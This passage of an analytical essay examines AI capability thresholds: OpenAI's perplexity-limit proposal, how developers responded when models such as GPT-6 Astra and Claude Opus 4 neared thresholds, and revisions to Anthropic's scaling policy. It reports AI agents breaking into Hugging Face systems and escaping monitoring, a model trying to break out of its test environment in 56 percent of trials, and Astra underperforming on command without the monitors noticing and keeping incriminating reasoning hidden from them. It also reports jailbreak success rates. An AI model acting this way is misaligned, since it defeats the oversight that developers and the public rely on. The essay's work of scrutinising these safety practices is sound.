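| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Perplexity has a large advantage for outsiders over the usual proxy tests because it removes much of the judgment involved in elicitation. Testers don't have to find the right prompt, give the model tools or overcome its refusals. Developers can also measure perplexity before later training begins. Pachocki expects it to stay informative after the current benchmarks have become too easy for models, since OpenAI has tracked it for years.

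He lists four weaknesses himself:

- developers use different test sets and training data, which makes scores hard to compare;
- perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about;
- it misses advances made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity;
- nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and as models approach it, smaller gains in perplexity will mean larger gains in ability.

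OpenAI's history shows how serious the problem with later training is. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training done after the base model. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

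Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how far apart two scores are. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of a model's avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about 17 percent if the floor is 0.30. Developers would be agreeing to a limit without knowing how large a reduction in avoidable error it represented.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, published on the day of the proposal, David Manheim (2026) raised a simpler problem with comparisons between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 104. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.65, so only the second appears to have gone past Pachocki's 0.68. Manheim thought that a fair proposal shouldn't leave competitors to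 explain why the rule needs adjusting. Staff at OpenAI replied that the proposal wasn't a specific rule and that adjusting for tokens isn't hard. They seem right about the adjustment, since developers could divide the total error by the length of the text in bytes.

The test data are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Keeping the code private makes sense, because once developers can train on a test set, a good score may show only that the model memorised it. But outsiders then can't repeat the measurement or see whether the sample is representative. The set is also fairly small, and the researcher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of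 the measurement.

A competitor can take the same test if OpenAI agrees, as Microsoft did with its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft reported 0.819 on the private set, in the same range as the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokeniser. Few others could make the comparison so easily, and a developer that obtained the code could train on it.

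A developer facing a limit would also have a reason to make its model score worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities its developer wants. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage the score on a known test set. An evaluator could make this more difficult by choosing new text after the developer hands over the model.

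Even an honestly reported score that everyone could compare would not identify a danger. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A threshold for biological weapons is very different, because the developer names the harm first and then looks for a test. A perplexity limit could still signal when to stop and look, and it might catch dangers that nobody had thought to list. But a developer that reached the limit would need other tests to find out what its model could do.

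PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The milestone may be harder to specify than the limit. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text, run every developer's base model on it and publish comparable scores. But to let a developer go past the limit, that body would also have to judge whether the developer could monitor the next model well enough, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence of that.

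## What developers did when a threshold was reached

Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had models come close to a threshold and have had to decide whether to delay a product, stop some work or pay for safeguards.

### Safeguards that arrived with the model

In February 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of its safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might use the model to make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The relevant threshold was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make or use such weapons. If a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If Anthropic couldn't do this immediately, it had to find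 a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release.

The warning came as competitors were hurrying to release models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered thorough tests anyway, and later called the delay painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

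The policy seems to have worked here, since staff raised a concern and the chief executive accepted a delay. But Anthropic was still building its ASL-3 safeguards, so a finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have meant a delay of much more than a week. The testers were under the kind of pressure that Karnofsky later described. Nothing suggests that they judged wrongly, but outsiders had only the company's account to rely on.

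In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on. It could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established this. The safeguards included filters against questions about weapons and tighter security for the model's weights, although Anthropic had narrowed its security standard just before the release. Anyone with an account could test the filters by trying to get past them, but outsiders had no way to test the security.

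OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, the company had already set out how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and working with outside experts. OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards to begin once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

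Both companies acted without waiting for proof of danger, which is the more cautious standard. But the timing makes it hard to tell how much the thresholds constrained them. A company that follows its rule strictly announces that a model may be over the threshold as soon as tests show it, and holds the model back if its safeguards aren't ready. A company that wants to avoid holding the model back announces the finding only once the safeguards are ready. These two approaches differ only if the safeguards aren't ready when tests first show that the model may be over the threshold.

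For both Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the company announced its finding, the safeguards and the release together. A well-prepared company would do this, but so would one that held back its finding until its safeguards were ready. The February case is more informative, because the safeguards were late and Anthropic found that the model was below the threshold. Three months later the safeguards were ready, and Anthropic found that it couldn't rule out the danger with Opus 4. Both judgments may well have been right, since Opus 4 was a more capable model, but a company that fitted its findings to its readiness would have left the same public record.

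Google DeepMind sets an early-warning alert below each of its Critical Capability Levels, so that a warning comes while there is still time to prepare. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert for cyberattacks but not the level itself. It thought a later version might reach the level within months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. Google gave up little by reporting this, because the model stayed on sale. An alert gives outsiders an early date to compare with later decisions, but Google still decides when a model has reached the level.

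### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

The fullest public record concerns GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. High and Critical are the two levels in OpenAI's framework. A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help;
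- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI was already dealing with a serious incident from earlier that summer, when its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

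On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced this the next day. It paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the model's weights. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

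OpenAI says it announced the warning within a day, before it had a firm finding or a complete set of safeguards. It could easily have waited quietly for better evidence. This is the clearest example among these cases of a company accepting the consequences of its threshold before it was ready.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of other tasks involving Astra were still on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspected a model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these found a likely violation of a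 critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. In the post of 18 August, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its infrastructure. But in August OpenAI had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI may have meant only that it had several reasons. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have paused training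 without the break-in.

OpenAI seems to have taken some steps because of the threshold. On 7 August, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security requirements to work involving Astra or cybersecurity, explaining that Astra might be Critical. These requirements kept many of the Astra tasks paused.

Before the break-in, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High in cybersecurity, but its monitoring still didn't cover every training and evaluation run in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was not being monitored at all. The break-in led OpenAI to close this gap in its monitoring.

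OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical and said in the same post that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra on 3 September. So OpenAI gave its warning early but announced its formal finding only once it believed the safeguards were ready. If OpenAI had made only the formal finding public, Astra's case would look just like those of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

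OpenAI at first limited the model to defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked advanced functions, such as creating exploits (working attacks on a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It planned to open some of these functions to vetted security specialists through a programme called Daybreak. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for a demonstration exploit under the ordinary safeguards and 92 percent with the specialists' access. The restrictions meant that OpenAI gave up some sales to people who wanted the blocked functions, but it could still sell the model for other uses.

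### How strong the evidence for Critical was

OpenAI published much of its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws.

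OpenAI's experts also gave Astra real software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

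Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have cited Irregular and used these results to keep Astra at High. The first condition for a Critical rating requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's decision to apply the stricter rating is some evidence against the view that developers always explain away unwelcome results.

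By September, however, OpenAI had less reason to avoid the Critical rating, because the safeguards were ready and the rating no longer prevented a release. The rating also showed customers that OpenAI had an exceptionally capable model. The decision on 7 August is better evidence of honesty, because OpenAI made it without knowing how much it stood to lose.

OpenAI also reached some more convenient conclusions about the same model. It judged that Astra was below Critical in biology, partly on the basis of four tests with these passing scores:

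| Biology test | Astra's best score | Passing score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which animal cells new coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The last three tests were new. OpenAI set their passing scores after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledged that setting them was difficult and said it expected to change both the methods and the scores. Astra missed all four passing scores by a clear margin, so small changes wouldn't have altered the result. The broad wording of Critical dates from 2025, but the scores used to apply it became public only with the results.

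The system card also reports that when testers instructed Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that Astra lacks an ability than it would be for a model that couldn't deceive its testers. The finding isn't evidence that Astra hid its ability in biology.

### Whether OpenAI met its own requirements

The April 2025 version of the framework was in force. It set standards for High safeguards but not yet for Critical ones, and it addressed that gap by committing the developer to a halt.

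| Required or expected at Critical | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | It paused Astra work that didn't meet its new controls and let some other Astra work continue |
| Use safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development | It isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitored every use of Astra with tools |
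| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | On 18 August it said a revision was still to come, and it then rated Astra under the existing framework |
| Use safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Its leadership decided that they did, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |

The most important requirement is to halt development. Read strictly, it obliged OpenAI to stop all further development of Astra on 7 August, because the framework also calls for extreme caution with models "forecasted to reach" Critical. OpenAI did not stop. It wrote on 18 August that some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements, and later wrote that it had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

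OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The promise to halt applies to a model that has the ability, and on 7 August OpenAI had found only that it couldn't rule the ability out. The promise also lasts only until the company has *specified* a Critical standard, which could take a few days, and work that already met the standard could then continue. On this reading, the framework required only a partial pause, and the halt was over before OpenAI made its formal finding.

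An outsider would need to see the Critical standard to judge this defence. The closest thing in OpenAI's announcements is a passage in *Path to Astra* that requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for severe attacks, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. A critic couldn't use these goals to show that a particular safeguard was inadequate. OpenAI published them on 1 September, four days after the large training run resumed, though it may have had a detailed internal standard well before then. The published evidence shows that OpenAI took the requirement seriously and stopped some work, but not that it met the requirement.

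OpenAI's original rule, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed no release above medium risk and would have been harder to satisfy. In 2025, OpenAI dropped the medium level, and the test became whether OpenAI judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI published some of its evidence about the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and other filters can block what the model doesn't refuse, but the calculation shows why OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone. Four private organisations attacked the whole system with more information than an ordinary user has, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's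 criteria for seriousness.

The evidence about harm that a model starts on its own is weaker. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead, as in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that such results don't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on in deciding to release Astra.

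OpenAI's leadership made that decision after seeing a full Safeguards Report, and the company published a summary. Some of the omitted details would probably help attackers, so OpenAI had good reason to withhold them. It could still have asked an independent group to read the full report and say publicly whether it agreed with the decision. The outside testers reported on particular abilities and jailbreaks, a much smaller job than judging whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

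Outsiders also could not measure how long the threshold had delayed the release. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning, but Axios noted in August that its release date had been unclear to begin with. If OpenAI had planned a late-August release, the threshold delayed it by about a week. If OpenAI had planned one in early September, the threshold may not have delayed it at all, though it still led to paused research and extra computing.

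### Restraint that no threshold required

OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards. The decision probably depended on the quality of the safeguards or the model's behaviour rather than on a new capability rating, since OpenAI had just released a model rated Critical. The Critical threshold may still have influenced the decision indirectly, because OpenAI's framework requires it to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. But nobody could have predicted from the published text that OpenAI would release one of these models and hold back the other.

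Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. He said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. The Associated Press reports in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by then.

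Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of specialists to security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, an article in the Russian magazine Profile. The article also mentions a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work is continuing and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

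The blog Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. Outsiders also wouldn't see when pretraining began, and the company alone would decide when its security was good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, partly answers this objection. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic disclosed, in the section on risks to investors, that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something. Anthropic is also unlikely to have invented the delay for Amodei's essay, which came out five weeks after the filing. But the quoted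 passage gives neither the old date nor the new one, so it supports a delay of more than a month without confirming that it lasted six weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The company was joining major share indexes that day, so index funds had to buy its shares, and investors had been able to read about the delay since October. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest that announcing restraint didn't seriously harm the company in the market.

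Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that aims to make later models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. He wants legislators to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In principle, someone with access to the company's records could easily check whether it followed the rule by looking at when training ended and which projects then used the model. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei didn't promise to publish such records or have anyone inspect them. The company also decides which research counts as safety work, and a better method for training models to follow instructions could easily be both safety and capabilities research.

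None of this followed from a capability threshold. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary choice to meet a higher standard. In the same essay, he asked for laws blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He apparently wants thresholds to bind the whole industry, with Anthropic relying on its own judgment until they do.

Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. That delay would be much longer than the 27 days between the first warning about Astra and its release.

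### What made the companies act

In the Astra case, OpenAI paused work in August because of a category it had defined in advance, and it did so on preliminary evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the view that thresholds are only for show. The definition also let outsiders compare the company's actions with its promise to halt. They could not do the same for the six-week delay at Anthropic because there was no similar promise.

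When the findings on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent and the formal finding on Astra were made, each model's developer already had safeguards it considered adequate. Developers should hope for this, since an early threshold is meant to give them time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards since February, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The earlier rating probably made the later one easier to accept.

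It also means that these cases tell us little about whether a developer would keep a promise when doing so would seriously harm its business. In the earlier calculation, a company keeps its promise if waiting would harm it less than breaking the promise. OpenAI could limit the harm from waiting because it decided what the Critical standard was and when Astra met it. If its staff had concluded that adequate safeguards would take a year, OpenAI would have had to halt for a year or adopt a more lenient standard. Nothing it did in August shows which it would have chosen. Anthropic removed its own promise to pause before it had to make such a choice.

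Much of the restraint that required the greatest sacrifice had causes other than thresholds. A break-in led OpenAI to stop frontier models from running code and to monitor work it had previously ignored. Anthropic's chief executive decided that the company should slow down. Leaders who care about safety may hold back a model whether or not a written policy requires it, and a company with less cautious leaders might not follow the same policy as readily. We can't separate the effect of the thresholds from the effect of the leaders, because there are so few cases and all of them are at companies whose leaders talk a great deal about danger.

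The record is also incomplete in a way that favours the companies. They publicise a pause or a stricter rating, but when a team explains away a worrying result, it usually publishes only a sentence saying that the model is below the threshold. We know about the week of extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet because a journalist reported it. Developers could make such decisions easier to examine by giving an outside evaluator their planned training and release dates in advance, along with the date of every internal warning. The evaluator could then say how long training or release was really delayed, and whether developers tended to drop warnings when the safeguards were late.

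## Whether a revised threshold shows learning or retreat

A company that changes a threshold nearly always says it has learned something. Anthropic gives reasons in its change log for most of its edits since 2023, and many of those reasons are sensible. But a company backing away from an inconvenient promise could give the same reasons, and its staff could sincerely believe them.

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem. Karl Popper wrote in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to forbid something, so that an observation could show it to be false. But a defender can always save a theory from an observation that contradicts it by adding an assumption. Popper accepted such an addition if it made the theory easier to test, and rejected it as ad hoc if it only explained the failure away.

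Astronomers twice tried to rescue Newton's theory of gravity in the same way in the nineteenth century. Uranus wasn't following the path the theory predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of it. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody ever confirmed a sighting, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals were respectable when Le Verrier made them, because astronomers knew where to look for each planet and might not find it there.

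Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, thought that a single change rarely shows whether a theory is in trouble, so he looked at a series of changes. He called a research programme progressive if its changes kept leading to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only accounted for facts that critics had already pointed out. He accepted that people can often tell the two apart only in hindsight.

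A threshold is a rule, not a theory, so the comparison is loose. But a revised threshold should still forbid something the company might want to do, and a series of revisions is better evidence of learning or retreat than a single one. Outsiders also need to be more suspicious of a company than of an astronomer like Le Verrier, who had no control over the planets, because the company writes the rule, trains the model and runs the test.

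### Five questions to ask of a revision

An outsider who can't see a company's internal discussions can still ask:

1. Did the company make the change before or after it had evidence about its next model?
2. Does the new wording restrict the company more than the old wording, or less?
3. Would the old wording have bound the next model?
4. Does the company still report how its models do on the old criterion?
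5. Who approved the change, and how much notice did outsiders get?

The timing of a revision matters because developers may judge a threshold less impartially once they have seen their model's test scores, just as people in the motorcycle accident experiments judged less impartially once they knew which side they were on. Outsiders rarely know when the developer saw the scores, so they may have to use the time between the revision and the next release as a rough substitute.

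Asking whether the next model would have reached the old threshold helps show whether the company benefited from changing it. If no model was near the old threshold, the company gained little by loosening it, so self-interest is a weaker explanation for the change.

An AI company that revises a threshold could report results against both the old and new versions for a model or two, so that readers can see what difference the revision made. Statistics offices often do this for a while when they change how they measure something.

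The approval process does little to distinguish the revisions below. Anthropic's board approves changes at that company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the decision. Neither company needs outside consent or has to wait before a change takes effect.

The table applies the other four questions to the main revisions. A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every change.

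| Revision | Timing | Direction | Would the old wording have bound the next model? | Record of the old criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0, October 2024 | A year after the first version | Mixed | Unclear | Change log and a list of lapses |
| RSP 2.1, March 2025 | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | Mixed | Probably | Change log |
| RSP 2.2, May 2025 | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Looser | Yes | Change log and redline |
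| RSP 3.1, April 2026 | 37 days after version 3.0 | Clearer, but harder for a model to reach | Unclear | Change log and redline |
| RSP 3.3, May 2026 | Three months after version 3.0 | Mixed | Yes, if the model helped experts without replacing them | Change log and redline |
| RSP 3.4, July 2026 | Weeks before a Risk Report that put progress at almost double | Mostly looser | Possibly | Change log |
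| Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | 16 months before the warning about Astra | Mixed | On release, in part | Change log |

The last column only partly answers its question, because both companies record what they changed but neither framework requires them to keep testing new models against a criterion they have dropped.

### Anthropic's revisions before version 3.0

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also listed four ways in which it had not followed the first policy to the letter. Besides the missing safety buffer, it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tasks it had named for testing autonomy, and left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

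Anthropic then extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, giving the plausible reason that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Version 2.0 also dropped the tests that Anthropic had specified in advance and that its board had to approve. Instead, the company had to make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which is the more cautious standard. The new rule may have been wiser, but it was harder to test in Popper's sense, because outsiders no longer had a fixed list of tests to hold the company to.

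The same version relaxed the response to models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. That ability had triggered stricter safeguards under the first policy, but under version 2.0 it triggered only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original level as a stand-in while it worked out what the threats were, and now thought that such abilities didn't call for the stricter safeguards. Anthropic cited no test result for this change in the log. But version 2.0 also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research.

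Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has done this, though anyone could have checked whether tests for the next level existed.

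Fifty-two days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, so the old promise would probably have required tests for ASL-4 by then. This is uncertain because version 2.0 had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and no longer sorted models into them. Anthropic had also done part of the work in version 2.1, which added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state but did not say how to test for it. The full change log records the dropped promise, but Anthropic's shorter summary of the update mentions only the new commitment to reconsider, and the list of versions has no redline for version 2.1.

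Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard has to protect against. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic now excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. It made the change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard.

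Anthropic argued that novices who wanted a biological weapon were more likely to get help through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from a stolen copy, and that only a small number of employees could carry out a theft. For automated research, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft. These points are reasonable, though a company can fix a jailbreak but can't recall stolen weights. But none of them depends on anything that happened in the spring of 2025, and Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it clarified which attackers the standard covered. It may have noticed the problem late, when its security team had to certify that it met the standard, but this is still the revision that looks most like a company adjusting a requirement to what it could deliver.

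### Four updates in under five months

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The earlier wording covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers a model that can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could get from design to release without recruiting one. The damage now need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse.

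The lower level of damage makes the threshold easier to reach, but the higher level of ability makes it harder. Suppose a model saves an expert team a year of work on a new pathogen, but the team still needs a leading specialist for one step. If the pathogen could do far more damage than COVID-19, the model would probably have crossed the old threshold, but it wouldn't cross the new one. The new wording is also more precise, so a specialist could judge much more definitely whether a model meets it. When a company makes a threshold both clearer and more lenient in the same edit, readers tend to notice the clarity first.

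Version 3.4 made five changes. One requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted part of a public Risk Report, though Anthropic notes that its previous report already did this. Another reduced the number of staff who must see the full report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic explained that some of the information had become very sensitive as the company grew. Under the policy, though, employees who read the full report are among those expected to object if Anthropic redacts too much from the public version. The most significant change was to the threshold for automated AI research.

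### How the threshold for AI research moved

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold more often than any other.

| Version | What counts |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No threshold for AI research as such |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective computing power |
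| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Replacing all research staff at a competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress expected without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI |

Splitting the threshold in version 2.1 looks like learning. An AI that can do a junior researcher's job is much less dangerous than one that makes the whole field move several times faster, and the two call for different safeguards. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case about the risks from a misaligned model.

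On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the level, which would otherwise soon have applied to Opus 4.6 or a model soon after it.

Anthropic can partly defend the change, because it was already doing much of what the lower level would have required without waiting for proof that a model had crossed it. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its finding. The Risk Reports introduced in version 3.0 also cover sabotage. The revision therefore changed what Anthropic had committed to more than what it did, though it also removed a threshold that was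 about to become useful to outsiders.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic would compare progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024, which outside researchers could measure from public models. Readers pointed out that the wording could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic chose the second in version 3.1 and called the edit a clarification. It had probably meant this all along, but this was also the more lenient reading, because a model is likely to double researchers' productivity well before it doubles the overall rate of progress. Version 3.1 also replaced the fixed period with the rate Anthropic would *expect* if AI were contributing little, which nobody can observe.

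The July revision dealt with a puzzle this created. For example, if the fastest past rate of progress was 1 and research is getting harder, the rate might now be 0.6 without AI and 1.3 with it. Under version 3.1, this would count as more than a doubling, because 1.3 is about 2.2 times 0.6. Under version 3.4, the rate must also be at least twice the fastest past rate, and 1.3 is well short of 2.

Anthropic wants the threshold to catch progress that feeds on itself, and argued that if AI only keeps progress steady, the trend may well continue as before. That is a fair reason, and the new condition at least refers to something people have observed. Anthropic also now requires that further acceleration "seems likely", where version 3.1 required only that it could happen. Both edits make the threshold harder to reach. Within weeks, the company estimated in its private Risk Report that progress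 was just below double the old rate.

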